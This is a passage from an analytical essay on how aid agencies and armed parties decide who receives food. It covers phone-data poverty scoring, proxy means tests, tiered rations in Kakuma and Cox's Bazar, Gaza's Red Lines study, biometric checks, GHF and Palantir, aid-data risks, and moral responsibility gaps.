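The researchers compared their method with ones the government could have used at the time, such as paying everyone in the poorest places or everyone in certain occupations. Phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the geographic options. They increased exclusion errors by 9 to 35 percent compared with methods that would have required a full register of households, which Togo lacked. These percentages are relative, so a 21 percent reduction would lower an exclusion error of 50 percent to 39.5 percent. Phone records were therefore a reasonable choice for a government without a register,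 but they would be a poor replacement for an existing one.

The results also do not account for household size. A subscriber who lives alone counts the same as one who feeds seven people, and the simulations based on household data assume that only the head of each household is paid.

Aiken and other researchers also tested the idea in wartime Afghanistan, on an anti-poverty programme. They identified the poorest households from phone records nearly as accurately as from surveys of consumption or wealth, and combining both kinds of data was more accurate than using either alone. The comparison covers only households whose phone records the researchers could obtain.

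People missing from phone data are likely to be among the worst off. A family that sold its phone for food has no score, and a widow whose SIM card was in her husband's name has none that describes her. Displacement changes whom people call and how often, so a model trained before the fighting may wrongly score everyone who fled. A damaged mast can also make a whole district look inactive. A phone that changes hands in a camp would mislead an aid agency much as such phones misled Lavender's users, though with less deadly results.

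### The dispute over formulas

Defenders of the proxy means test point out that agencies often cannot afford to help everyone. The World Bank (2018) argues that in such cases, better targeting can determine whether some displaced people live or die. Sikandra Kurdi, of the International Food Policy Research Institute, told The Star that once people accept that some selection is unavoidable, the test "is a fair way to do it", though no "magic bullet". Two families with the same entries get the same score, regardless of their personal connections. If the data already exist, as in Lebanon, an agency can also score a whole register in an afternoon.

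The saving disappears if staff first have to collect the data. Development Pathways calls the method costly and slow for that reason, and Aya Majzoub of Amnesty International makes a similar complaint about national schemes in the Middle East. Both sides can be right, because the critics are counting the cost of home visits, while those who report a saving are counting the cost of the calculation.

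The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Agencies could publish the formula, but they often withhold it so that people cannot adjust their answers to it. Development Pathways quotes a refugee in Lebanon who concluded, "It is luck! The computer picks names". Some field staff did not know the criteria, or told people that the selection was random. De Soye and Saghir drew on 12 discussion groups with 150 Lebanese and Syrian participants, in which both those who received aid and those who did not described the selection as inconsistent and seemingly random.

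Chance in the data decides many cases near the eligibility threshold, so the impression that selection is random is not far wrong there. It is wrong for families far above or below the threshold. An agency could reduce suspicion without publishing every weight by showing refused households the entries it holds on them. A father who lost his job could then see that the register still lists him as employed, and appeal. Fear of cheating is a poor reason to withhold these entries, because the family supplied most of them.

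Some exclusions come from rules that officials wrote, so more accurate weights would not fix them. Maysa, a Jordanian woman married to an Egyptian, told The Star that she believed Jordan's welfare programme had treated her as a single applicant because her five children lack Jordanian citizenship. Human Rights Watch reports that the programme counts only the Jordanians in a household.

### Committees, categories and whole districts

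An agency can instead ask residents to choose who gets aid. Residents know things that no register records, such as who has stopped sending their children to school or who gets money from a son abroad. A programme in Burkina Faso had village committees choose destitute people to receive free health care. *Low coverage but few inclusion errors in Burkina Faso* found that the committees chose few people, but most of those chosen qualified. A committee that names only the most obvious cases will have a low inclusion error but a high exclusion error.

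The method works less well in cities. *A community-based approach to indigent selection is difficult to organize* describes the trouble researchers had with it in a formal neighbourhood of Ouagadougou. Those two studies were done in peacetime. For humanitarian crises in cities, *Discussion Informed by Recurrent Lessons from a Systematic Review on Targeting Practices* warns that neighbours may not know one another, because so many have recently moved, and that leaders may leave out people they do not know or dislike. Newly displaced families are likely to be unknown to their neighbours and left out by leaders.

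The fairest comparison comes from a national cash programme in Niger, where researchers randomly assigned villages to selection by committee or formula. The proxy means test was better at finding households with low consumption. Villagers who received nothing also regarded the formulas as more legitimate than the committees, the reverse of what critics report from Lebanon. This is probably because villagers could see whom the committee favoured, whereas refugees in Lebanon did not know how anyone was chosen. Earlier research cited by Altindag and colleagues found committees no more accurate than formulas but sometimes more popular with recipients. According to *Healthy Food Voucher Programs*, Indonesia combines the two in its peacetime food subsidy by letting districts adjust the formula's list.

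Categories such as old age or disability are easier to explain than either. Everyone can see the rule, and someone who turns 70 or loses a leg qualifies without waiting for a new survey. But the rule misses poor people outside the category. *Household-based cash transfer targeting strategies in Zimbabwe* found that giving priority to rural households short of working adults passed over many vulnerable children, because the poorest households were often not the ones short of workers. The study covered peacetime welfare, but such a rule would also miss a refugee family with two healthy parents and no permission to work.

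de Soye and Saghir favour Lebanon's disability allowance, which is open to people of every nationality and, unlike other aid there, caused no resentment between Lebanese and Syrians. The consultancy that published their article designed the allowance. Their case rests on acceptance more than accuracy. An allowance for disabled people answers a need that a consumption formula would miss, but it cannot serve as a list of the hungry.

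The remaining option is to choose a small area and help everyone in it. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 households are poor. If 280 of those poor households are in one district of 400 households, an agency that serves the whole district misses 120 poor households, about half as many as the formula with the 58 percent error, and it needs no scores. If the poor are spread evenly, the district contains only 160 poor households, and the agency does no better than a lottery. Ouagadougou was closer to the first case, but a city where displaced families rent rooms in every quarter may be closer to the second.

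Universal aid can also greatly reduce poverty where nearly everyone is poor, if there is enough money to fund it. Using Jordanian data from 2013 and 2014, Verme and colleagues estimated that UNHCR's cash, which went to fewer than half of cases, lowered the poverty rate from 69.2 to 61 percent. Giving the same cash to every case would have lowered it to 39.3 percent. WFP's food voucher, which went to almost everyone, lowered it to 32.3 percent without any cash.

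An agency that can't afford a full ration for every household can divide what it has among all of them. De Soye and Saghir write that people may prefer a smaller amount that reaches more households, and that recipients often share their aid informally, which undoes careful selection. If the agency can fund 400 full rations for 1,000 households, each household would get 40 percent of a ration. That could be enough for a family with some earnings, but not for one with no other food.

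## How a shortage is turned into a cut-off

Measuring need and setting the cut-off are separate steps, even when one program does both. A survey or a score estimates how badly off each household is. The cut-off depends on how many rations the agency can pay for.

Suppose an agency ranks the same 1,000 households by predicted consumption and serves the poorest 400. A donor then cuts its grant, leaving enough money for 300. The manager lowers the threshold from $70 to $62 per person per month, and 100 households lose their aid. Nobody in those households has found work or moved to a better house. Their scores haven't changed, so an appeal against wrong data can't help them.

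The manager decided that 100 households would bear the whole loss. All 400 could have stayed on the list at three-quarters of a ration for about the same cost. The donor reduced the total, which meant somebody had to go short, but did not choose any household. The formula ranked the households but did not determine how many to serve. More accurate weights might have kept the family in 350th place on the list, but only by removing another.

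### Cut-offs, tiers and triggers

WFP planned a single cut-off like this manager's for Dzaleka, a camp in Malawi with more than 65,000 refugees. It had covered up to 75 percent of their food needs since 2022. According to its announcement on allAfrica, *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi*, 35,000 people would keep receiving cash for half their food and the rest would get none. Divided equally among everyone in the camp, the same money would have covered about 27 percent of each person's food needs.

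Tiered rations replace the single cut-off with several, so a household just below one of them loses part of its ration instead of all of it. Managers then set both the boundaries between tiers and the amount each tier receives. They can change the amounts without reassessing anyone.

An automatic trigger releases money when a forecast reaches a set value. The Philippine Red Cross has one for typhoons rather than for war. Its model combines a storm's forecast track and wind speed with housing data to predict the share of homes the storm will destroy in each municipality. Suppose the fund pays out only if the model predicts, three days before landfall, that at least 10 percent of homes will be destroyed in each of three municipalities. If the predictions are 14, 12 and 11 percent, the fund pays out and volunteers begin work planned in advance, such as strengthening roofs. They wait if the third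 figure is 9 percent, even though the predicted damage in the two worst-hit municipalities is the same.

Nobody has to approve the payment during the emergency, because the people who wrote the rule made the decision months earlier. They also chose which mistake to risk, since a low trigger means paying for storms that turn away and a high one leaves some towns without early help. Deciding in advance makes aid faster. When floods hit Bangladesh's Sylhet district in 2026, WFP used a scheme of this general kind to get warnings and cash to 100,000 people within 24 hours. Staff still need a list of families to pay, because a trigger doesn't determine who in a town receives the money.

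### Four categories in Kakuma

Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement, in north-western Kenya, house refugees from South Sudan, Somalia and other countries at war. WFP used to give everyone there the same ration, measured against a minimum food basket that covers basic nutrition. The ration fell from 80 percent of the basket in 2023 to 40 percent in late 2024, and to 32 percent in June 2025. In its *Kenya Country Brief June 2025* (2025), WFP expected contributions to drop by more than 65 percent that year and announced that it would no longer feed everyone from August.

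WFP, UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services had by then sorted households into four categories, here and in the Dadaab camps near Somalia. The table gives each category's share of the refugees, from the World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026), and its ration as a percentage of the basket.

| Category | Share of refugees | August 2025 | December 2025 | 2026, to September |
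|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 29% | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3: partially self-reliant | 16% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4: self-reliant | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other 11 percent had no category, in some cases because they had moved away. The last increase took effect in February 2026 according to one WFP update, and in April according to a WFP plan revision. A family that stayed in Category 2 received three times as much in mid-2026 as in August 2025, because its ration changed with the agency's funding. Funding also determined what Category 3 received. These households got no food in August 2025, even though the agencies classify them as only partly able to support themselves.

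WFP's *Kenya Country Brief August 2025* (2025) reports that the first tiered distribution reached 512,887 people, or 69 percent of the refugees, which matches the combined share of Categories 1 and 2. Divided equally among all the refugees, that food would have given each about 20 percent of the basket, which is what Category 2 received. Compared with equal shares, the tiers doubled Category 1's ration by giving nothing to refugees outside these two categories. Category 2's ration fell from 32 percent in July because of the shortage, not the tiers.

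The World Bank's account doesn't show how far software assigned the categories. It describes 18 months of discussions in which more than 6,000 refugees helped identify what separates households that can meet their basic needs from those that can't. The agencies combined the results with trading licences, employment data, dates of arrival and a government register, which staff had compiled by going from house to house. The register covers 102,177 households, so a program very probably did the matching. But the World Bank lists these inputs without giving any weights or formula, and nothing in its account points to machine learning. Agencies don't need a formula to rank people. UNHCR's *Mapping of Targeting and Prioritization Approaches* (2023) includes a proxy means test in Egypt, a scorecard in Morocco and a joint programme with WFP in Rwanda that selects people by category.

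Some residents say they were put in the wrong category. Nakuwa (2025), in *Reduced Rations*, interviewed Dominic Longolol, an interpreter who lost his job with the Kenya Red Cross in the budget cuts. His family is in Category 4, and he says nobody explained the criteria. If this is a mistake, an employment record from before he lost the job would explain it. Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck report in allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid* that no refugee they spoke to, in any category, supported the system. They list single mothers among those meant for Category 1, yet one of their interviewees, a jobless single mother with young children, was in Category 3. The researchers conclude from such interviews that errors are widespread. Interviews can show that errors happen, but measuring the error rate would require visits to a random sample of households.

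WFP began informing Category 1 households in February 2025, and families who thought they were in the wrong category could then appeal through a process run by several agencies. Households moved to a more vulnerable category on appeal would have missed the August distribution, which was meant to last two months, so WFP planned an extra one for them in September. On 28 July, before the tiers took effect, demonstrations in Kalobeyei turned violent. WFP attributes the unrest to the funding cuts in general, while Bakewell and her colleagues link the new system to protests in which police killed at least two people.

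### Three tiers for the Rohingya

Bangladesh hosts nearly 1.2 million Rohingya, most of whom fled attacks by Myanmar's army in 2017 or the later fighting there. On 1 April 2026, WFP replaced their uniform food allowance with three tiers. In the camps at Cox's Bazar, "extremely food insecure" households kept $12 per person per month, while "highly food insecure" households dropped to $10 and "food insecure" households to $7. On the island of Bhasan Char, where food costs more, each amount is a dollar higher.

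In its press release of 2 April, WFP (2026) presents the change as a transition to needs-based support and says it was "not driven by funding considerations", although the next sentence mentions global funding constraints. Bangladesh's top official for the camps put the shares of households at 33, 50 and 17 percent, according to Arab News' *UN looks to boost food security for Rohingya in Bangladesh*. If those shares match the three tiers and households are of similar size, the average payment is about $10.15, 15 percent less than $12 for everyone, which saves roughly $2.2 million a month.

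The saving doesn't prove that WFP's account of its motives is false. But WFP could have used the money it took from other households to raise payments for those it found worse off, and it raised no one's basic payment. The most vulnerable households do qualify for $3 a month per person in fresh-food vouchers, according to The Express Tribune's *UN looks to boost food security for Rohingya in Bangladesh*. If those vouchers are new, the saving is smaller.

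Based on its food-gap analysis, WFP says even $7 is enough to meet minimum food needs. That holds only if the household can pay for the rest of its food. MSF South Asia, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that the Rohingya are not allowed to take formal jobs, and quotes a refugee who can no longer make ends meet. Her testimony shows hardship under the new system, but not whether WFP put her in the wrong tier. Refugees had also objected before the change, pleading not to let children go to sleep hungry, as Maung Shwe (2026) reported in *Crisis in the Rohingya Camps*.

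In its update, WFP calls the method a "vulnerability targeting model", which could be a statistical formula or a set of fixed rules. WFP's press release says the top tier includes households headed by children, households with disabled members, and households headed by women or elderly people without an able-bodied man. Staff could apply rules like these to a register with a simple filter. The release doesn't explain how WFP separated the other households or how a family can appeal.

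### The Red Lines calculation

Aid workers in Kenya and Bangladesh started with households, but in January 2008 Israeli officials calculated how much food the whole of Gaza needed. Hamas had seized Gaza the year before, and Israel's security cabinet had decided to limit the goods going in. The deputy defence minister had approved 106 trucks of basic humanitarian goods a day, 77 of them carrying basic food. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Food Consumption in the Gaza Strip* (2008), known as "Red Lines", is a set of slides that tests whether this amount was enough to prevent malnutrition.

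Officials divided Gaza's 1.48 million people by age and sex and used figures from Israel's Health Ministry to assign each group a daily portion. The average was 2,279 calories per person. They converted the total into truckloads, based on five delivery days a week, and then made two deductions, as UPI reported when the slides became public in 2012.

| Step in the version of 27 January | Truckloads a day |
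|---|---|
| Food for the whole population | 170.4 |
| Minus food produced in Gaza | 68.6 |
| Minus an adjustment for "culture and experience" | 13.0 |
| Food that has to come in | 88.8 |
| Food already planned, including wheat by conveyor belt | 89 |

The adjustment added flour, oil and sugar and removed more fruit, vegetables, dairy products and meat. It lowered the requirement from 101.8 truckloads to almost exactly the number already planned. An assumption about local fruit had a larger effect. An earlier version, dated 1 January, contains two totals, 126 and 104 truckloads, and most of the difference comes from assuming that local produce could meet half of Gaza's need for fruit instead of a tenth. According to the slides themselves, this estimate needs further examination, and local vegetable production will halve within months.

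The ministry released the slides after a three-and-a-half-year court battle with Gisha, an Israeli human rights group. Its covering letter described them as drafts that officials had never used as a basis for policy towards Gaza. In a summary published by Jadaliyya as *New Details of Israel's Gaza Food Consumption 'Red Lines' Presentation* (2012), Gisha calls this statement perplexing, because the import quotas precisely matched some of the quantities in the study. The match is weak evidence that the study determined the quotas. It fits equally well with a study that justified a limit already in force, since officials had approved the 106 trucks before they set out to validate that number. Actual deliveries were lower, at about 90 trucks per scheduled working day in the year to June 2008. Before the blockade there had been about 400, by Gisha's count in The Forward's *Israel Counted Calories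 in Gaza Blockade Study*.

Both versions state that the analysis ignores how food is distributed inside Gaza. If ten people average 2,279 calories each and five of them eat 3,000, the other five get 1,558, which is less than the 2,200 that the study's own table lists for a woman of 30. Food in the shops also doesn't help people who can't pay for it. Gisha accepts that the policy did not cause widespread hunger, but reports that unemployment rose from 26.4 to 45.4 percent within a year and that far more people came to depend on aid. The best reason to accept the errors of scoring is that a household survey can identify those families, which a truck count can't do.

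### Two households one point apart

Suppose an agency scores need from 0 to 100 and can help only households that score 70 or more. A family that scores 70 receives a full ration, while one that scores 69 receives nothing. If each score is typically off by eight points and the errors are independent, the chance that the first family is actually needier is about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. For two families 20 points apart, the chance that the higher-scoring one is needier is about 96 percent.

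These figures give reasons both for and against ranking by score. Impartiality requires an agency to help the most urgent cases first, and across most of the list a score helps it do so. A manager can fairly add that any cut-off leaves somebody just below it. But families scoring 70 and 69 differ as much in the aid they receive as families scoring 100 and 0, and the data can't justify that. A family wrongly scored below the cut-off will also miss out at every distribution until somebody corrects the score.

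A lottery gives the two families the same chance, since the agency can't tell their claims apart. Nobody can win it by hiding a job or befriending a committee member, and the agency can hold a new draw every few months so that the same people don't always lose. But drawing lots for the whole list would sometimes feed a shopkeeper and turn away a widow with nothing, even though the agency knew that she needed the aid more. The agency could avoid most of this by combining scores with a lottery. With 300 places, it might serve the 250 households with the highest scores and draw lots for the last 50 places among the next 100. A one-point difference would still matter for households at the edges of that group, but it would change their chance of aid by 50 percentage points instead of 100.

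If everyone gets a smaller, equal share, no one is left without food, and the agency saves the cost of scoring households. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," a mother of two in Kakuma told Bakewell and her colleagues. The researchers argue that giving food to a household that could have managed without it does little harm there, because families share, while cutting off a household by mistake can kill. They assume that virtually everyone in Kakuma is poor, but whether that is true depends on how poverty is measured. In the World Bank's 2024 survey, 85 percent of refugees in Kakuma were poor by an index that includes schooling, work and housing, but 49 percent lived on less than $2.15 a day.

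Equal shares work badly for a family with no other food. Suppose one family can buy 70 percent of its food and another can buy none, and the agency has 60 percent of one family's ration to give. With equal shares, the first family has 100 percent of its food and the second has 30. If the agency gives everything to the second family, they have 70 and 60 percent, which is better. But if the score ranks them the wrong way round, the first family has 130 percent and the second has nothing. As long as the score is right more than half the time, the poorer family gets more food on average from ranking than from equal shares. But it still gets nothing in a month when the score is wrong, so the score needs to be right far more often than that before an agency uses it to decide which family gets all the aid.

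Tiers limit how much a family can lose by being misclassified if the gaps between them are small. A Rohingya family that WFP wrongly places in the lowest tier instead of the highest loses $5 of $12. In Kakuma in August 2025, a family wrongly placed in Category 3 instead of Category 1 lost its entire ration. Relatives can make up for some of these mistakes. Longolol's mother, who is in Category 2, shares her food with his family, but he says they all go short.

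## Aid controlled by a warring party

In Kakuma and Cox's Bazar, WFP both scores households and supplies the food. In Gaza, Israel controls what enters, and in May 2025 its government also planned to control who could collect aid. Under such a system, a family in desperate need can go hungry because a camera fails to recognise the mother or because the father is on a military list.

### How an identity check decides

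To enrol a person for biometric checks, staff photograph their face or scan a finger or an iris, and software turns the image into a string of numbers called a template, which the agency stores with the person's register entry. At the distribution point, a scanner makes a new template and the software calculates how similar the two are. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so someone has to set a match threshold, the lowest similarity score at which the software accepts the person.

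The threshold determines how many registered people the software rejects and how many impostors it accepts. In this invented example, 10,000 registered people come to a site each day, along with 100 impostors who try to collect aid in someone else's name.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a registered person | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of accepting an impostor | 0.01% | 0.1% |
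| Registered people rejected per day | 200 | 50 |
| Impostors accepted per day | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The strict threshold turns away 150 more registered people every day and stops about one more impostor every 11 days. A bank might accept that trade-off to protect its customers' savings, but it makes little sense when distributing food parcels.

A second scan helps if the first failed because of bad light or a dirty lens, but not if a bricklayer's fingertips have worn smooth or a woman's record contains someone else's fingerprint because of a mistake at enrolment. These people get food that day only if the site accepts other proof, such as a card or a code sent to a phone, and someone there is allowed to overrule the scanner. If only a supervisor in another town can do that, the software has in effect made the decision. A person too ill to come needs to send someone the agency has agreed to accept.

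### Screening against a security list

A registration check compares a person's face with one stored template to confirm that this is the person who enrolled. Security screening compares it with every face on a list of suspects. The same camera can do both, but a registration check stops impostors from taking a recipient's ration, while screening turns away people whom an armed force suspects, regardless of need.

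Screening also produces more false alarms, because the software compares each visitor with thousands of people. Suppose a site checks 10,000 adults a day against a list of 5,000 suspects, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Each innocent visitor then has about a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, so the software wrongly flags about 50 people a day. If 20 real suspects come that day and the software detects 18 of them, nearly three in four of the people flagged are innocent.

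A wrongly flagged person can do much less about the error than someone whose fingerprint scan failed. Guards may refuse to explain, because an explanation would reveal who is on the list, and arguing may lead to arrest. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli soldiers had pulled the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd at a checkpoint in Gaza after facial recognition flagged him. They interrogated him and released him two days later without explanation. At a food site, even a correct match can leave a suspect's children, who are not on the list, without food.

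### Gaza in 2025: the plan and the practice

Israel stopped all food, medicine and fuel from entering Gaza on 2 March 2025, with the stated aim of pressing Hamas to release its hostages. In May its cabinet approved a plan to distribute food through a few centres in the south. Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition* cites an NPR report that people would register at these centres, pass a facial recognition check and collect parcels for their families. Biometric Update found no details of which company would supply the technology. Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) adds reports that Israeli soldiers would vet recipients and that Israel would admit 60 trucks a day. That would be a tenth of the number during that year's ceasefire and fewer than the 106 a day that officials had approved before the Red Lines study.

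Israeli officials said an advantage of the new system was that screening would let them exclude anyone with links to Hamas, according to RNZ (2025). Another official told NPR that the plan was also part of a strategy to move civilians into a smaller area so the army could take more territory. James Elder of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, objected that the plan seemed designed to use control over essential supplies "as a pressure tactic".

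The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a private organisation backed by the United States and Israel, was to run the centres. Its planning document promised that aid would have "no eligibility requirements" and depend only on need. It also said that GHF would coordinate all movements with the Israeli army, so GHF could have kept its promise even if soldiers turned people away on the approach road.

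GHF began distributing food in late May. It told Fox News that people collected boxes first come, first served, and that fit young men often got there before women, children, older men and disabled people. It therefore seems unlikely that everyone had to pass a face scan at a gate, although cameras could still have scanned the crowd. In July the Associated Press reported an American contractor's claim that some cameras at the sites had facial recognition, that the names of people already in the system appeared on a screen, and that Israeli soldiers watched the footage alongside American analysts. Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the sites' logistics, denied gathering intelligence.

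In August GHF announced a pilot in which families could reserve a parcel. Southey's *The Cost of Aid* reports that they had to create online accounts linked to personal information and photo ID, and that people who refused risked exclusion. GHF presented the reservations as a remedy for the race to the boxes, and they could help a woman who would otherwise lose that race. A numbered ticket could do the same without a photograph. Southey reports only that GHF had "experimented" with biometrics, potentially including mandatory face scans, so compulsory facial recognition is well documented only as a plan.

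Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* reports that Israeli forces or security contractors killed more than 2,600 people who were seeking food at or near aid distribution sites during the four and a half months GHF operated. GHF stopped distributing food when a ceasefire began in October and announced on 24 November that it was ending its work in Gaza.

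### Palantir at the coordination centre

The US military opened the Civil-Military Coordination Center (CMCC) on 17 October 2025 to monitor the ceasefire and help aid reach Gaza. It was set up in the former headquarters of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), in the Israeli town of Kiryat Gat. By 11 December it had helped move more than 30,000 truckloads of aid and commercial goods, according to CENTCOM's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025).

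In February 2026 three unnamed diplomatic sources told Drop Site News that Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, had a permanent desk at the centre. They said its representative sat in the room where staff followed aid convoys by drone and fed data on convoys and distributions into Palantir's systems. Palantir did not answer the outlet's questions, and its published replies to critics predate the sources' account. In its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), sent five months before the centre opened, the company dismissed a UN rapporteur's claims about its work as "unsupported and unsubstantiated allegations".

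Palantir sells Foundry for managing supply chains and Gotham for military work, including targeting. Its documentation describes a feature that lets Gotham users query data entered in Foundry. Drop Site News infers that an armed force could "in theory" use information about aid convoys to choose targets, but did not establish that the centre was using either product. It did find photographs that appear to show a third Palantir product, Gaia, which displays a battlefield on a map.

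Later reports add some evidence that Palantir was present at the centre. Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026) reported in August that Palantir supplied the centre's platform and that employees of a contractor, Barbaricum, operated the software. Turkey's Anadolu Agency lists Maven among the systems there. If that is right, a targeting system and the tracking of aid shared a building, but this would not show that anyone used data from one for the other.

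In May, Reuters reported that Washington would close the centre and hand its duties to an international force, a story carried in Ynetnews' *US to close flagship Gaza mission as Hamas tightens grip*. The Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee Gaza, denied that the centre was closing. By late August it was still operating as the International Gaza Support Center, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel may expel UK and European officials from postwar Gaza center*.

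### How aid data can reach those who choose targets

Palantir also works for WFP. Their partnership began with a pilot in 2017, and WFP's supply chain system, DOTS, runs on Foundry. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners who want WFP to end the partnership, quotes a leaked internal audit from August 2025 that found WFP had not adequately addressed "key privacy concerns" about DOTS. WFP nevertheless renewed the contract in July 2026 for another five years.

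Two customers of the same supplier do not share data unless someone connects their databases, and WFP said in 2019 that Palantir would not have access to data identifying the people WFP helps. Outsiders can inspect neither the contract nor the system, so they have to take this largely on trust. According to a France 24 investigation carried in Acento's *La ONU renueva su contrato con Palantir*, some WFP employees worry that Palantir could train its AI on recipients' data.

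A government can also obtain the data by taking part in registration. From 2018 UNHCR and Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees, recording their fingerprints and other personal details and issuing the cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had then sent details of at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, whose army they had fled, so that its government could decide whom to take back. Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000.

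Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said staff had told them only that registration was for aid. UNHCR replied that staff had asked each family separately whether Bangladesh could share its data with Myanmar, and that refusing did not affect aid. Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how often staff skipped the question. But even if staff ask properly, a refugee who needs the registration card to get food may be afraid to refuse anything asked at the same desk.

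Armed parties can require aid groups to hand over data in return for access. In 2025, according to MSF, Israel required international aid groups to submit complete lists of their Palestinian staff for security vetting or risk losing permission to operate. Aid groups objected that handing over the lists would expose staff to retaliation. If a government demanded lists of aid recipients on the same terms, an agency would have to choose between protecting people's privacy and feeding them.

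Aid data can also be stolen, without any agreement to share it. On 14 May 2026 intruders accessed the application that people in Gaza use to register for WFP's food and cash. Goldberg and Loy reported in *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack* that the breach exposed names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations from about 600,000 households. More than two million people had entered their details, so the breach may have exposed most of the register. Bir (2026) reported in *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households* that, according to an anonymous whistleblower, an independent expert had warned WFP of weaknesses two days earlier. WFP suspended the application and said that the attack had no direct link to Palantir's software. Nobody has claimed responsibility.

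Such a list could help someone choose targets, since Lavender's inputs reportedly include changes of phone and address. Israel already controls the Palestinian population register, so it would learn little from names and ID numbers, but it might learn more from current phone numbers and neighbourhoods.

No public evidence shows that data collected for aid led to a particular strike. Drop Site News describes a technical possibility, and Southey discusses what would follow if GHF's data reached targeting systems. The lack of public evidence does little to show that this has never happened, because armed forces do not publish the source of each phone number they track.

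Withholding data can also be dangerous, because convoy data can protect aid workers if the right people see it. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated its convoy's movements with the army. The army's inquiry found that officers had mistaken the vehicles for ones carrying Hamas gunmen, and that details of the plan had not reached the drone crew.

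### Diversion and double registration

Identity checks are meant to stop other people from taking food intended for the hungry. In December 2018 WFP accused the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, of letting this happen. Its monitors had evidence of trucks removing food from distribution centres, and at seven centres in the capital, Sanaa, as many as 60 percent of listed recipients said they had received nothing. WFP wanted to register people's fingerprints, irises and faces. Taking a fingerprint at handover would make it much harder for a local official to claim falsely that a family had collected its ration, though it would not prevent theft from trucks.

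The Houthis objected that WFP's insistence on controlling the data violated Yemeni law. WFP replied that it needed the system to make sure food reached the intended recipients. Each side had reason to distrust the other's control of a register showing where millions of people lived, since the Houthis were a warring party and WFP was a foreign agency collecting data on people under Houthi rule. In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid for 850,000 people in Sanaa, whose rations the checks were supposed to protect, though it continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. It resumed deliveries about two months later, in August, after the Houthis agreed to registration.

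Checks can also find people who are listed twice or should not be listed. In 2018 UNHCR and Uganda's government verified the country's refugees biometrically after allegations that officials had inflated the numbers. The count fell from about 1.4 million to 1.1 million. Some of the missing 300,000 had gone home or died, and others may have missed the exercise, so not all were fraudulent entries. Even if only half were false, food or money was being wasted on more than one entry in ten.

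The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. Israel National News' *Trump administration to close Gaza monitoring center in Israel* reported a May 2026 claim by the Board of Peace that the share of aid diverted had fallen from 90 percent to less than 1 percent, but gave no supporting data. UN tracking in the summer of 2025 did show that people intercepted nearly nine in ten UN aid trucks before they reached their destination. But the UN counted interceptions by hungry crowds and armed gangs together, and a face scan at a distribution centre would have stopped neither. In July 2025, Reuters reported that USAID, the American aid agency, had examined 156 thefts or losses of US-funded supplies and found no report that Hamas had benefited. The State Department disputed the finding, and aid groups cannot always tell who robbed them.

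Hamas can also raise money without stealing aid. In October 2026 Israel said Hamas was demanding about 10,000 shekels ($3,200) for each truck of merchants' goods. The Times of Israel's *Israel said blocking US firm from breaking ground on Gaza base* reported that the head of Gaza's truckers' union had confirmed that the Hamas-run economy ministry asked for this sum, which the ministry called a donation towards civil servants' pay. Screening the families who collect free food does not stop Hamas from charging a levy on commercial imports.

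### People who stay away

An identity check can exclude people who are too afraid to come. Before GHF opened its first site, many Palestinians feared that Israel would use face scans to track or target them. Thousands of people came anyway when it opened, and they overran it. The crowd showed how hungry people were, but nobody could tell from it how many others had stayed at home, or whether they feared the cameras, the soldiers' guns or Hamas, which had told people not to go. To measure the effect of the checks, researchers would have to visit households that did not collect food and ask why.

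Fear of collecting aid does the most harm when the person who stays away is the only one who can collect it. A father who once worked as a clerk for the Hamas-run government may believe he is on a list, whether or not he is, and his children go without food if nobody else can make the journey. If the check is only for registration, an agency could let him send a neighbour with his card, but this would defeat the purpose of security screening.

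An agency can reduce fears about what later happens to recipients' data by keeping less of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2019 policy allows it to store a recipient's biometric template on a card that the person keeps, instead of in a central database. A scanner compares the person's finger with the template on the card, so the agency has no store of fingerprints for an army to demand or a hacker to steal. But the system can't detect someone who enrols twice under different names, because that requires comparing each new fingerprint with everyone else's. This limitation matters little in a camp where double registration is rare.

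## Who is morally responsible

When a face scan turns away a hungry mother, or a program marks the wrong man as a fighter, everyone involved can point to someone else. The guard or the officer followed the screen, the engineers never saw the case, and the manager or the commander approved a procedure, not a decision about that person. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for it. Some philosophers think learning machines create such gaps. Applied to a program that recommends targets, their argument goes like this:

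1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The reviewer who approved the wrong target lacked control or foresight.
3. So did the people who designed the program.
4. So did the commanders who put it into use.
5. A program cannot be morally responsible for anything.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.
7. But someone ought to be responsible for it.
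8. Therefore there is a responsibility gap.

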